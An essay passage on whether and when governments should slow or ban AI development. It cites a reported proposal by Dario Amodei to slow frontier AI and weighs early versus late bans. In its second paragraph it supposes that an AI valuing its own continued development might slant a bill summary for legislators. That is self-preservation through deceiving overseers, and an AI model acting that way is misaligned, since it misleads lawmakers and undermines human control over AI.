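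Whether to slow or stop AI development is itself a political decision. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei had proposed deliberately slowing frontier AI development, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had signalled support. President Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others resisted the proposal, arguing that the industry doesn't need new laws or regulations to make its technology safe. OpenAI has said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

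Anyone who can sway political decisions could also try to sway decisions about whether to restrict AI. Legislators might ask a chatbot to summarise a bill that would ban its maker's next model. A system that valued its own continued development would have a reason to slant the summary, and so would a company that stood to lose money. A developer behind its rivals might instead use AI to exaggerate the danger and win a pause that let it catch up.

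This objection is much stronger against a decision that people postpone. A parliament that votes before anyone has built a superintelligence faces lobbyists and present-day chatbots, whose effects on opinion are modest and mostly fade. If it waits until the system exists, it may have to ask the system's users, or the system itself, whether the system is safe. An early ban is also easier to reverse, since a later government can lift it but may not be able to remove a system that runs the country's power grid.

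A ban is fragile because it is easy to reverse, and supporters of building a superintelligence would need to win only once. If a government had a 10% chance of abandoning the ban each year, the chance of it falling within ten years would be about 65%. Several countries would also have to keep the ban at the same time, and the benefits they were giving up would put each of them under pressure to drop it.
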